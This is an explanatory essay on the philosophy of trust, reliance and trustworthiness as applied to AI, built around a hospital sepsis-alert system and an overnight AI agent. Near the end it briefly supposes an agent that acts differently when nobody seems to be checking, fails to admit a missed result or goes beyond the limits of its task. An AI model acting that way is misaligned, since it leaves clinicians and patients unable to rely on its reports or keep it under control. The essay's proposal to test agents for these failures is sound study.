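# AI trustworthiness and public trust in AI: what each is, how each is measured, and what developers owe

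## What is the difference between trust, reliance and trustworthiness?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy in a given matter if it deserves to be trusted in it, though philosophers disagree about whether a machine can deserve trust at all. People also call the companies that build such systems and the institutions that use them trustworthy. Trust is an attitude towards a system, company or institution, and public trust is that attitude across a population, which researchers usually measure with surveys. Governments want both trustworthiness and public trust. The European Commission set out principles for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and a 2018 House of Lords report called public trust in the safe use of personal data "paramount" to the spread of AI in Britain (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, *Before and beyond trust*, 2021). But advertising can raise trust in a company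 without making it more trustworthy, and people may not notice when a company does become more trustworthy.

Philosophers and management researchers developed most of the vocabulary for trust between people, and an example makes it easier to follow. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. Suppose a hospital buys a vendor's software, which reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results and displays an alert when they suggest that sepsis is developing. A doctor on the ward sees the alerts and decides whether to start treatment. The software monitors one of her patients, an elderly man with a chest infection, who has never heard of it.

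### Who trusts whom, and with what

McLeod writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* that trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property. Someone who trusts another person accepts being vulnerable to them and relies on them to be competent and willing to do the thing in question. A trustworthy person is competent and willing, and may also need to be willing for the right sort of reason. Most of the philosophical argument is about that last condition.

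Trust is usually limited to particular matters. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, described it as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X." The doctor may trust the vendor to report software faults but not to quote a fair price. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that a patient may trust a physician with prescriptions but not car repairs.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), preferred a slightly different form, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Her version draws attention to B's discretion, since B has to judge how to look after C and can go wrong by doing too much as well as too little. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has not acted as a trustworthy babysitter. A vendor that quietly extended its sepsis software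 to ranking patients for discharge would make the same mistake, even if the rankings were good.

Some philosophers think the three-place form is secondary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes Paul Faulkner's argument that infants trust their mothers without a task in mind. It also includes Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton's comparison of trust with love, in which they point out that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love *for* something in particular. These are good reasons to doubt that all trust has three places, but they are weaker objections to using the form in the hospital case, where the parties are strangers or colleagues with definite jobs. The form is useful there mainly because it shows what a vague question leaves out. "Do you trust AI?", for example, doesn't specify which party is trusted (B)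 or what it is trusted to do (X).

Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. The person who trusts gives someone else the chance to do harm and expects them not to take it. Too much checking removes that vulnerability, though nobody has said exactly how much is too much. If A trusts B to drive straight home and then secretly follows B's car all the way, A has stopped trusting B, whereas buying extra insurance before lending a car to a teenager seems compatible with trust. A doctor who orders her own blood tests after every alert, and acts only on the test results, hardly trusts the alerts.

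### The betrayal test

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, which people can do even when they have considerable doubts. Holton says they need only plan on the thing happening. People rely in this way on chairs, buses and the weather.

Baier argued that trusting someone leaves us open to betrayal, while merely relying on them leaves us open only to disappointment. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

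Suppose a cable in the hospital comes loose and an alert never appears. The doctor has reason to be annoyed. If instead the vendor had known for a year that its software missed sepsis in patients on a common heart drug, and had said nothing, she would have reason to feel betrayed by the vendor's staff.

The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager who they half expect will misuse it, hoping the gesture will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and a bad outcome would probably disappoint such parents without betraying them. A trusted person can also fail purely by accident, and feeling betrayed would then be a mistake. So the test is better read as whether betrayal is possible between these parties in this matter, rather than whether every failure is a betrayal.

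It also leaves unexplained why betrayal is possible in one case and not in the other. Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, described trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase that has stuck. Some theorists think no extra factor is needed. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is to judge the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their reasons for performing. This view is simple, but it doesn't distinguish Kant's neighbours, who only relied on him, from his friends, who trusted him.

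### Four candidates for the extra factor

Baier's own answer was that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Her best example is a food shop where someone has deliberately poisoned goods on the shelves. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They *trust* the shopkeeper only to the extent that they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. This account explains how people can keep relying on someone they no longer trust, and how trust and reliance can be mixed in one relationship.

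Holton pressed a counterexample to the view that trust is reliance on someone's goodwill. A swindler who asks a kind stranger for money relies on the stranger's goodwill, but nobody would say that the swindler trusts the stranger. Cogley tries to repair the account by adding that the person who trusts believes the other person *owes* them goodwill, which the swindler does not believe. He also ties the feeling of betrayal to the sense that someone has violated an important relationship. The repair fits trust in friends and parents well, but it fits less well when people trust a passing stranger for directions.

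In 1996, Jones kept goodwill and added the expectation that the trusted person will be "favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on her. This explains why trust can be unwelcome. Suppose a consultant goes home early, assuming that an off-duty colleague will keep an eye on the sepsis alerts. The colleague doesn't mind being thought kind, but she does mind that he is counting on her. Jones later dropped goodwill because she decided that a narrow reading of it left out too many cases and a broad one meant little more than "some positive motive". She kept the idea of responding to another's dependence.

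That idea has difficulty with cases where the trusted person doesn't know that anyone is counting on her. Hawley describes a daughter whose friend has promised her a lift home from a party. Her parent hears of the promise, drinks several glasses of wine and can no longer drive. The parent seems to trust the friend, yet the friend made the promise to the daughter and may never think of the parent. Much of the trust around the sepsis system is similar, because the programmers who wrote it will never learn that a particular doctor relied on it on a particular night.

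Hardin explained trustworthiness in terms of self-interest. On his account of "encapsulated interest", B is trustworthy to A because B wants the relationship to continue and therefore treats A's interests as part of B's own. This account suits parties who know little about each other's motives beyond what each stands to gain, such as a hospital's purchasing department and a software vendor. The vendor wants the contract renewed, so it has a reason to care whether the hospital is satisfied.

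In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod objects to Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he wants to keep them near him so he can daydream about them sexually. He has an interest in the relationship and serves most of the women's interests, so he is reliable. But they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason, and as long as they do not know it, he can ignore their interest in not being objectified without losing anything. The patient in the hospital, by contrast, has no relationship with the vendor that it would want to preserve, so on Hardin's account the vendor has reason to consider his interests only as far as the hospital presses them.

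Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) defines trust without reference to motives: A trusts B to do X when A thinks B is committed to doing X and relies on B to keep that commitment. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, and a job or a role can confer them. Suppose you always bring too much lunch to work and a colleague relies on you for the leftovers. You have made no commitment, so he has no complaint if you bring less one day. If the two of you regularly eat together and discuss the next day's menu, a commitment begins to form, and you could then let him down. Your goodwill may be the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain on Baier's account, but Hawley can explain it by the commitment.

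Andrew Kirton gives a counterexample from a shipwreck. An enlisted sailor struggling in the water trusted his naval rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, and he nearly drowned and felt betrayed. If that was trust, he trusted them to *break* a commitment. A defender of Hawley could answer that the rescuers had a deeper commitment to save whoever was in most danger, but this begins to stretch the meaning of "commitment", as happened with "goodwill".

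None of the four accounts is generally accepted, and some philosophers have concluded that trust comes in several forms. The commitment account has a practical advantage for institutions, because outsiders can read and check commitments such as sales claims, service contracts and professional codes, while a company's goodwill is hard even to identify. The account also implies that a vendor that keeps modest promises may be more trustworthy than one with better software but less realistic promises. Yet Hawley herself doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, and Bennett (2023) tries to answer her in *Trusting groups*. Jones, by contrast, allowed that firms and government bodies have wills in a broad sense of the word.

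### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management researchers studied a different question, which was why one employee trusts a manager and another does not. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something the truster considers important, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This definition separates trust, the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it.

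That willingness depends on three things a person perceives in the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skill to have influence in a specific domain, so an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is how well the other party seems to stick to principles the person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs follows a principle, but people who reject that principle will see the firm as having low integrity.

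A person can have two of the three factors, ability, benevolence and integrity, but lack the third, as Mayer and colleagues show with the example of a would-be mentor. An honest, well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works could damage an employee's career by telling the wrong people the wrong things. An able, honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might benefit the company by using a mistake the employee had confided. Mayer and colleagues treat each factor as a matter of degree, and expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the employee has had much chance to observe benevolence. They also include the propensity to trust, a trait of the person who trusts, because some people start out more willing to trust than others, regardless of whom they are dealing with.

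They also argue that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. Cooperation does not prove trust either, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any wrongdoing. These workplace examples show the same distinction that Baier draws between trust and reliance.

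Researchers can measure the model's three factors with survey questions, as Mayer and Davis did themselves. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (1999) followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised trust in top management. Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the effect. Such a study measures *perceived* trustworthiness. If employees rated a dishonest management highly on all three factors, the model could correctly predict that they trust it, but not show whether they should.

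Mayer and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, it covers only trust in a party whom others perceive as acting "with volition", which describes the vendor's managers better than the alert on the screen. Benevolence is hard to attribute to the alert for the same reason. Second, the definition requires the person to recognise the risk. The patient who has never heard of the sepsis system recognises no risk from it and so, on this definition, does not trust it. Baier allows unconscious trust, so she could say that the patient trusts whoever is looking after him, with whatever instruments they use.

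### Distrust

Most philosophers do not equate distrust with the absence of trust, because it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. People may not trust a physician to fix a car, but that does not mean they distrust her. Distrust also differs from simply deciding not to rely on someone, because it implies a criticism. A doctor may choose not to rely on a colleague because he is busy, but if she avoided him because she distrusted him, he would be hurt to find out.

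Hawley argues that neither trust nor distrust fits where there is no commitment. On her account, A distrusts B to do something when A thinks B is committed to doing it but A will not rely on B to do it. She gives the example of two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West. Each may try to predict whether the other will shoot. A stranger who shoots shows many vices, but he does not show untrustworthiness. A University of St Andrews summary of her work gives the example of a doctor who has never undertaken to supply opioids, and so does not earn distrust by suggesting another treatment.

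The definition of distrust is too broad. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, imagines Hillary, who fully believes an online shop's promise to deliver by Christmas but buys from a local store to support it. She fits the definition because she recognises a commitment and does not rely on it, yet she distrusts nobody. Tallant adds that the person must hold back *because of* doubts about whether the other can be relied on. This excludes Hillary, but it does not obviously exclude Jason D'Cruz's financier, who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He buys it because he doubts the borrowers, and it still sounds odd to say that he distrusts them.

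A doctor on the ward may mute the system's alerts for different reasons. She may have had no training and have no view of the system, or she may prefer her own routine. Or she may think the vendor promised more than it delivers, which is distrust. If she is right, better training will not remove that distrust.

### The four combinations

Trust is one party's attitude toward another, and trustworthiness is a property of that other party, so either can exist without the other. In this case, the doctor (A) either trusts or does not trust the vendor (B) to supply warnings that work on her ward's patients (X).

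Suppose she trusts the vendor and it is trustworthy. It tested the software on patients like hers and tells the hospital what the software tends to miss. She acts on an alert for the elderly man, and he gets antibiotics in time. Her trust may still be well placed only by luck. If a brochure persuaded her, she would have trusted a bad product just as much, and her trust would not be what philosophers call warranted.

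Suppose next that she trusts a vendor that is not trustworthy. The vendor tested the software on younger patients and didn't disclose how poorly it did on older ones. The doctor takes the blank screen as reassurance, and treatment starts late. People who trust in this way usually lack information. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, and they had no way of knowing that she was unqualified. The doctor has no way of knowing about the software's poor results either, and her patient, who is harmed by the mistake, knows less than she does.

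In the reverse case, the vendor is trustworthy but the doctor does not trust it. Perhaps an earlier product on the ward gave false alarms every night, and she now dismisses every alert, including the correct ones. The patient suffers the same delay as before, but re-engineering the software would not help him, because the doctor lacks a reason to trust it. Between people, Durán and Pozzi note, the cause of such distrust is often prejudice. Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice describes listeners who give a speaker too little credit because of the speaker's race, gender or class.

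In the last case, the vendor is untrustworthy and she does not trust it. She ignores the alerts and examines her patients as before. The hospital has wasted its money, and a staff survey would show a trust problem. But her patients are safer than if she trusted the software, so a campaign to build confidence in it would put patients at greater risk.

Kerasidou and colleagues use a version of this point to criticise health policy. Their example is care.data, an English scheme to reuse general practice records for research and other purposes, which the authorities withdrew after public objections. Officials often cite it as a lesson in what happens when the public loses trust. Kerasidou and colleagues think this account leaves out that people had raised concerns about commercial use and privacy, and nobody took them seriously. They also report legal scholars' view that gaps in English law protect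 technology companies and leave clinicians answerable for defects in the systems they choose to use. They advise policymakers to stop asking the public for trust and first build enforceable rules that make reliance reasonable. The case for such rules is stronger because patients in a hospital bed cannot help trusting somebody and are in no position to check the vendor's work themselves.

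## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

The doctor on the ward can trust or distrust the vendor's staff, because they are people who can make and break promises. It is less clear whether she can trust the alert on her screen. She acts on it, her patient suffers if it is wrong, and she may well say she trusts it. Many philosophers think people can only rely on software, so she would be using the word loosely. Others think trust in a machine is real trust, though they disagree about why.

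*Intentional machines* (Starke and colleagues, 2022) separates two claims that sceptics usually make together: that we cannot trust AI, because the idea is confused, and that we should not trust it, because doing so is dangerous. An analysis of trust might show that trusting a machine is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs, but only facts about how people and companies behave could show that it does harm.

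### Why a machine might be the wrong kind of thing to trust

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sorts theories of trust into three families. On rational accounts, to trust people is to predict, after weighing the odds, that they will do as expected, whatever their motive. On affective accounts, such as Baier's and Jones's, the person who trusts counts on the other's goodwill. On normative accounts, the trusted party ought to do the thing and is to blame for failing. All three involve confidence, a belief in the other's competence, and vulnerability, and Ryan accepts that people can have all of these towards AI. The argument then runs:

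1. Affective trust requires a party that can be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. AI systems have no feelings, even if developers program them to imitate some.
2. Normative trust requires a party that others can hold responsible. AI systems are not responsible for what they do.
3. Rational trust requires neither, so AI systems qualify for it. But a prediction that ignores motive is only reliance.
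4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

The claim about rational trust matters most, because without it AI would pass one of the three tests. Ryan supports it with Onora O'Neill's observation that trust doesn't always follow past performance. Parties to a peace treaty or an amnesty may trust people who have broken their word before. We also expect two competent people with the same evidence about someone's record to agree on how reliable that person is, but not necessarily on whether to trust them.

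*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about medicine. It makes a point about motives similar to Ryan's, and notes that even Hardin, who explained trustworthiness by self-interest, "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". Hatherley also argues that trusting people involves judging what they ought to do, whereas relying on them only involves predicting what they will do. Once a clinician knows that a patient trusts them, they have an obligation at least to try. But only a party that can be blamed can have an obligation. If an AI system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be odd to blame the software. The software therefore has no obligation, and the patient's attitude towards it is not trust but something Hatherley compares to confidence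 that the sun will rise.

That comparison goes too far, because sepsis software was built for a purpose and the sun was not. It makes sense for a doctor to say that the software *ought* to have caught a case. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, also objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy, contrary to Hatherley's claim that no familiar account does. A sceptic can answer that any such account must really describe reliance, but this answer assumes Ryan's claim about rational trust without supporting it.

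*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (Al, 2023) draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who both tried to explain trust by asking what human need it meets. Al takes from them the idea that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability to one another. Trust can do this only if the trusted party responds to it. For example, a colleague who learns that you are counting on her has a new reason to turn up. Narrow AI systems, which are built for limited tasks, cannot respond in this way, so Al concludes that we should place our trust in parties who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible.

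This gives a reason to take trust between people as the standard, which Ryan and Hatherley mostly assume. It also leaves room for trust in animals and institutions, since Al thinks they could be responsive. Ryan, also a sceptic, disagrees about animals. He thinks a dog that tears up the couch, like a broken lift, can disappoint its owner but not betray him.

"AI cannot be trusted" is also ambiguous. Ryan says that people who claim to trust AI have misplaced their trust, but misplaced trust is still trust. The patients of the unqualified psychiatrist Zholia Alemi, for example, trusted her. The sceptics' arguments are therefore better read as showing that AI cannot *deserve* trust, which is a claim about trustworthiness. Similarly, Jonathan Tallant thinks people can trust a ladder but are mistaken to do so, because they credit it with features that only agents have.

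### Whether trust in AI lets companies escape responsibility

Suppose a fault in a self-driving car's decision system causes a crash. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car had made its own decision. According to the argument from harm, calling the car trustworthy makes this excuse sound reasonable, because it presents the car as the party that let the passengers down. Durán and Pozzi report that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson expects malicious developers to evade liability by blaming their systems' autonomy or consciousness.

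Ryan is partly responding to Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that somebody has to answer for the harm, and that companies that develop, deploy or use AI have the same duty as the makers of any other product. If this slows their product releases, Ryan thinks the delay is worth it.

The excuse would be a bad one, but it is less clear that talk of trust makes it more likely to succeed. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, suspects instead that responsibility gets lost because many organisations design, deploy and maintain the same system. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman also offer some evidence that people who are willing to judge a machine's trustworthiness are no more likely to consider it fully morally responsible. This is reassuring about the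 public, though a company's lawyers might still exploit the confusion. Companies can also escape liability through gaps in English law that leave clinicians answerable for defective systems, and those gaps would exist even if everyone spoke only of "reliance".

Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt raise a different worry, that promoting trust in accurate machines will make patients think less of physicians who are sometimes less accurate, and will weaken the moral sense of trust. Hatherley argues that if AI systems outperform clinicians at diagnosis, prognosis and choice of treatment, clinicians will be obliged to defer to them. Patients would then depend on machines for judgments that used to be part of a trusting relationship. Nickel points out that this worry hardly depends on the claim that trusting AI is impossible, since patients could lose the relationship with their doctors whether or not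 their attitude to the machine counts as trust.

### Trust without a motive to count on

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò reject Ryan's claim that trust without regard to motive is just reliance. In what they call simple trust, a person relies on something to achieve a goal and plans to do so without gathering more information about whether it can. Suppose the doctor spends her first months with the sepsis software comparing its alerts with her own examinations. At this stage she only relies on it. Once she knows roughly how often and in what way it is wrong, and acts on the alerts without revising her opinion of them, she has simple trust. If she also believes that the software is trustworthy, she has what Ferrario and colleagues call paradigmatic trust. On this account, reliance becomes trust through a change in the doctor, so the software does not need feelings or obligations.

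Sceptics should accept part of the account that defines trust as reliance without monitoring, because constant checking does seem incompatible with trust. But Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require monitoring at all, since people rely on many things they never check. If trust were just unmonitored reliance, Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they stopped comparing his walks with a clock, and Baier's distinction between them and his friends would disappear.

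Nickel's objection is more practical. Simple trust is an attitude the clinician takes towards her own need to check. It includes no expectation that the software *ought* to work, so on this account she has only herself to blame if her trust proves unwise. But the vendor would also be to blame if it had hidden the software's poor results on older patients.

Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, also describes trust as not questioning, but responds directly to the argument that machines cannot betray us. For Nguyen, trusting something means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests the ground before each step. She relies on the ground because she has to put her weight somewhere, but she doesn't trust it. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and walks along thinking about something else. This kind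 of trust is a general disposition, so it can survive an occasional doubt, and it comes in degrees.

Nguyen accepts that betrayal is a sign of trust and argues that people do feel betrayed by objects. Climbers react to a failed rope with something much sharper than disappointment, and survivors of earthquakes write about no longer trusting the ground. Nguyen's explanation is that we use trust to make outside things part of our own agency, much as our hands and memory are. When one of these things fails, we feel something like what we feel when our hands shake or our memory fails, but Nguyen does not think we can morally criticise a rope.

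Trusting an object can involve more than trusting its manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know how worn that rope is, however good the manufacturer's intentions were. Nguyen adds that the people who build machine learning systems often do not understand how the systems work, so confidence in those people is not enough to establish what a system will do.

Nguyen's account convincingly describes how many people relate to their software, but it does not refute Ryan. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the forms directed at agents, so a sceptic can accept it and still deny that machines qualify for the others. The account is useful because it separates different kinds of what sceptics call mere reliance. A doctor who reads alerts critically and a doctor who no longer thinks about them both rely on the software, but the second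 will be much slower to notice when it starts to fail.

In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) disputes the formula that all these arguments share, that trust is reliance plus an extra factor. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she treats trust as a primitive stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and that people take towards their senses, objects and surroundings as well as other people. If she is right, the fact that machines lack the extra factor would prove little about whether we can trust them. But Coliva leaves aside what makes someone trustworthy, so the doctor still has to decide whether this software deserves her trust.

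### Obligations that belong to someone else

Nickel agrees that trust involves an "ought" but rejects Hatherley's assumption about who must bear the obligation. On his account, a doctor trusts an AI application when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority over an important question, because she expects both that it will answer well and that it should. Discretionary authority is the authority to settle questions that existing rules leave open. For example, a doctor who used to judge for herself whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment has handed over part of her discretion if she now decides largely by a colour-coded risk score.

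The "ought" comes from the application's function. Software for predicting which patients will return to hospital ought to predict that, just as a clock ought to tell the time. For Nickel, the moral obligation concerns the application but falls on the people who designed and deployed it. They owe it to the clinician because they invited her to give up some of her own judgment. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp also start from function, but they attach the obligation to the AI system itself.

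One objection is that the doctor then trusts those people, not the software. Nickel leaves this open, while Margit Sutrop defends the view that trust in AI is trust in the humans behind it. Nickel suggests that a clinician might trust the practitioners *through* the application, much as a listener forms an opinion of a composer through the music, perhaps without knowing the composer's name. He also gives the example of someone in quarantine who comes to trust a delivery person they never see.

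If trust in AI does reduce to trust in people, Nickel and Ryan are closer than they appear, since Ryan allows that we can trust developers and companies. But Nickel also explains that the developers have a special obligation to the doctor because they invited her trust. And he shows why she has to judge the practitioners and their application separately, since either can be good when the other is bad.

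The account has some support among people who work on medical AI. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that an international panel of experts agreed to define trust in health care AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. The panel also agreed that trusting a system in this way leaves a person open to betrayal. Their agreement suggests that people can use the definition without first settling the philosophical dispute, though it does not show that the definition is correct.

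Starke and colleagues make the bolder claim that machines have intentions in some sense. Their argument, as Durán and Pozzi present it, begins with the Berlin key, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The key can't be removed from the lock without locking the door, so it helps to enforce a rule among the people who use the building. Starke and colleagues conclude that the key is an agent in a minimal sense, and that an AI system, which can also adapt to its surroundings, is at least as much of one. On this view, users can judge an AI system's reliability, competence and intentions. If it produces discriminatory results, for example, they have less reason to trust its intentions.

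Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that come with trust, and the example of the key supports their doubt. It seems more natural to attribute the intention to whoever wanted the door locked. If a key has intentions, so does almost any tool that restricts its user, and the sceptics could accept that machines have intentions of that kind without giving up anything important. An argument that AI systems have intentions would have to rest on something they do that keys don't.

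### Which concept of trust should we use?

The replies so far are all about what trust is. The philosopher Juri Viehoff argues that we should also ask which concept of trust it would be best to have. People already say that they trust a map application or the battery in their phone, but under most philosophical definitions this is metaphor or error. Viehoff treats the disagreement as a problem in conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts by what they do for us and changing them if others would do better. On this approach, someone who wants to restrict trust to agents has to show that the restriction is useful, and can't just appeal to intuition or to the fact that a machine is not a person.

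Viehoff says a concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, account for how they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He then compares a concept that applies only to agents with a wider one, such as Nguyen's, assuming at first that everyone adopts and understands the same concept.

We have practical reasons to keep track of both the narrow and the wide concept of trust. The narrow concept covers cases where we can motivate others by counting on them, and it explains how expectations move people to cooperate. Distrust in this sense involves doubt that someone will meet a commitment. The wide concept covers cases where we have stopped checking. It explains how settled habits help people coordinate and how people extend their abilities with tools. Distrust in this sense is a disposition to keep questioning.

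The feelings seem harder to explain with the wide concept, since betrayal seems to need a betrayer. Viehoff answers that "betrayal" is often too strong a word even between people. For example, a teacher whose student misses an online meeting is only slightly annoyed. Viehoff argues that all failures of trust share the sudden reversal of an expectation, which a violinist whose bow fails during a concert also experiences. This argument is the weakest part of the comparison, because Kant's neighbours would also have been surprised if he had slept in, and the betrayal test was meant to distinguish such surprise from betrayal.

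People do not all share one concept of trust. Viehoff borrows Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are using and the one they actually apply. For instance, teachers at a school may think "parent" means a biological parent but use it for whoever looks after the child. In these terms, Ryan and Al worry that people will apply "trust" to machines as if they held the wide concept, while still expecting the care and responsibility that belong to the narrow one.

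Viehoff notes that people could remove this mismatch either by no longer calling machines "trustworthy" or by changing what they take the word to mean. A sceptic may reply that the second is unrealistic, because the word will keep its warm associations whatever philosophers recommend, and companies will take advantage of them.

Viehoff grants that risk, but mainly argues that only something that can be trusted can be distrusted. If trust is limited to agents, people who dislike a technology can decline to rely on it, but they cannot distrust it. Yet large companies often deploy systems that are hard to understand, that serve the companies' own aims, and that other people are more or less forced to use. Those people need to be able to distance themselves from the technology and to feel anger and resentment towards it. Viehoff thinks this is worth more than the protection against gullibility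 that comes from limiting trust to agents.

Another benefit is that if people openly treat a system as something that could be trustworthy or untrustworthy, its designers may try to meet that standard, much as a teenager who is lent the car may become more responsible. Designers are under less pressure if they can reply that people could only ever rely on the system. A concept of trust with no expectations beyond unquestioned use would also put little pressure on them, so Viehoff leans towards a moderate concept such as Nickel's. He leaves the question open because the answer depends on how people would actually use the words.

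A sceptic can reply that the doctor should distrust the vendor. If she mutes the alerts because the vendor promised too much, she already distrusts it without trouble. Anger at the software might even help the vendor because, like trust in the software, it directs attention to the wrong party. Viehoff's argument is stronger when nobody outside can tell whom to distrust. Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it and a hospital connects it to its discharge system. A patient who says "I distrust the discharge software" has made a reasonable complaint, even though he does not know who is at fault. "I would rather not rely on it" would be a poor substitute, because he cannot choose whether to rely on it.

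### Agents that make promises and refuse requests

Ryan and Al both limit their claims to narrow AI. Ryan set general AI aside as speculative in 2020, and Al says only that narrow systems cannot respond to trust. The AI agents of 2026 are not narrow in any clear sense. They take on tasks their developers did not foresee, work for long periods, tell users what they are going to do, and give reasons when they refuse. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the older conclusions to them without rechecking the premises.

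Suppose the hospital has such an agent follow up blood results overnight. The doctor tells it she will be in the operating theatre until four and is depending on it to page her deputy if one patient's results get worse. The agent replies that it will. At two o'clock a relative asks it for the results, and it refuses, explaining that the patient has not given permission.

Al's premise about responsiveness is the most open to challenge here. If the agent checks the results more often because the doctor said she was depending on it, then her trust has served the function Al assigns to trust and has made her less vulnerable. Al could insist that the agent must respond for the right sort of reason, but that would move the argument from the function of trust towards Ryan's concern with motives. Researchers could also test the premise by giving agents the same task with and without the information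 that a person is depending on them, and seeing whether any difference in behaviour persists when nobody seems to be checking.

Ryan's premise about feelings is harder to test. He already allows that a machine could imitate an emotional reaction, so a polite refusal is no evidence against him. But trust probably doesn't always need feelings. Nguyen reports O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. If so, the lack of feelings excludes AI from some kinds of trust but not others.

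Commitment is a closer case. "I will page your deputy" has the form of a promise, and Hawley ties trust to such commitments. The agent may well be able to remember the promise and keep it, or decline to make it if it lacks access to the pager. But if it forgets, the doctor can't do much to hold it to its word, because it has no job or reputation of its own to lose and cannot compensate the patient. The commitment seems to belong more to the hospital, as it would if a receptionist had made it on the hospital's behalf. This resembles Nickel's account, with the complication that nobody at the hospital or the vendor chose to make this particular promise or knew about it.

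Herman Tavani imagined a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, refuses to run a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach the hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but he conceded that the robot would not have betrayed him, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan cites this with approval. The argument is less persuasive for an agent that considers each request and answers differently when the circumstances differ, since no programmer wrote a rule for each case. Still, giving reasons for a refusal does not make an agent answerable for them, and those reasons may not be what caused the refusal.

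Philosophers have recently tended to look for a position between full trust and mere reliance. In *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, Donati (2025) argues that our dealings with autonomous agents have a moral complexity that our reliance on inanimate objects lacks. She rejects both the view that trust in these agents is simply misplaced and the attempt to apply "genuine" trust to them. Her account fits the overnight agent better than Hatherley's comparison with the sun does, though it leaves open what to call the middle position.

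Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes the more definite proposal that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems in medicine and war should, at least at first, think of themselves as handlers, like the handlers of working dogs. Wood hopes that they will eventually come to see the systems as collaborators. The comparison helps clarify responsibility. A dog acts on its own and its handler may trust it with her life, yet nobody would let her escape responsibility by blaming the dog. If that is right, we can trust an agent and still hold the people in charge of it responsible.

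Wood also distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. He takes the distinction from Malle and Ullman's research on how people use words related to trust. A weapon that strikes less reliably could be more ethical if it does not strike when civilians are near. But Wood describes such safeguards partly as evidence that the deployers sincerely respect the laws of war, so some of the moral trust in this case is trust in people.

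On present evidence, the sceptics' claim about responsibility still holds for agents and their claim about feelings has not been refuted, but their claim about responsiveness is no longer safe to assume.

### What depends on the answer

Hatherley and Ryan would both prefer the term "reliable AI". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, has also attacked the phrase "trustworthy AI". Changing the term would discourage people from expecting care from a machine, but it might also narrow what buyers ask for. A hospital that wants a reliable overnight agent will test whether the agent pages the right person. The hospital might not think to test whether the agent admits that it missed a result, or stops when it reaches the limits of what the doctor asked it to do, though these tests are worth doing whichever term is used.

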